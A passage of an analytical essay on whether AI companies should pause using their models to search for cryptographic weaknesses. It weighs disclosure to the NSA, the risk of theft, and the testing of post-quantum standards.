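Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). Goldwasser wants careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Americans stop looking, their adversaries may find the same weaknesses first, and defenders will get no warning. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their statement and added that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

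Their own experience supports the argument. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third could probably do so too. But the companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, and few others can match their models. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", so foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not.

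One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the time Anthropic had to search with a better model than any Chinese company's. The lead may be longer in cryptographic research than in general, since the companies used unreleased models. But pausing that research doesn't slow the general progress that gives foreign models the same skill.

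The case for a pause is stronger than its critics acknowledge. Defenders already know they should replace the old algorithms, and a better attack wouldn't change that advice. But it would give spies something more valuable to steal. This happened to the NSA when the Shadow Brokers published a tool it had kept for years. If rivals are more likely to steal an attack than to discover it, the companies can protect people by not developing it until more of the old algorithms have been replaced.

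That reasoning covers only attacks on cryptography that people are about to abandon. Even there, some research helps, because organisations need to know whether large RSA keys and P-384 are safe as a temporary measure. It doesn't cover the post-quantum standards. Billions of devices will soon depend on them, and a weakness will be far easier to deal with if somebody finds it before the move. Yet Chen's reported warning to OpenAI's staff included lattice problems. If the other companies have stopped that work too, the American laboratories best able to test the new standards are no longer doing so as the world hurries to adopt them.

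A narrower pause would make more sense. The companies could stop improving attacks on the old algorithms for a fixed period, perhaps until they finish converting their own systems in mid-2027, while continuing to attack the new ones. Each company would still have to trust the others not to work on attacks against the old algorithms, which may be hard when the same mathematical ideas apply to both.

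Letting the NSA see findings first is reasonable if it uses the time to warn defenders, as it did on December 2. But the agency also breaks codes, so it will sometimes want to leave a weakness unfixed, as it did with EternalBlue. Software makers already work to a deadline, after which the finder publishes. The government could accept a deadline too, with a longer period for mathematical weaknesses and an independent panel to review any extension. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work at a level they are not allowed to read. Without a deadline, they could lose access to their own discoveries indefinitely.
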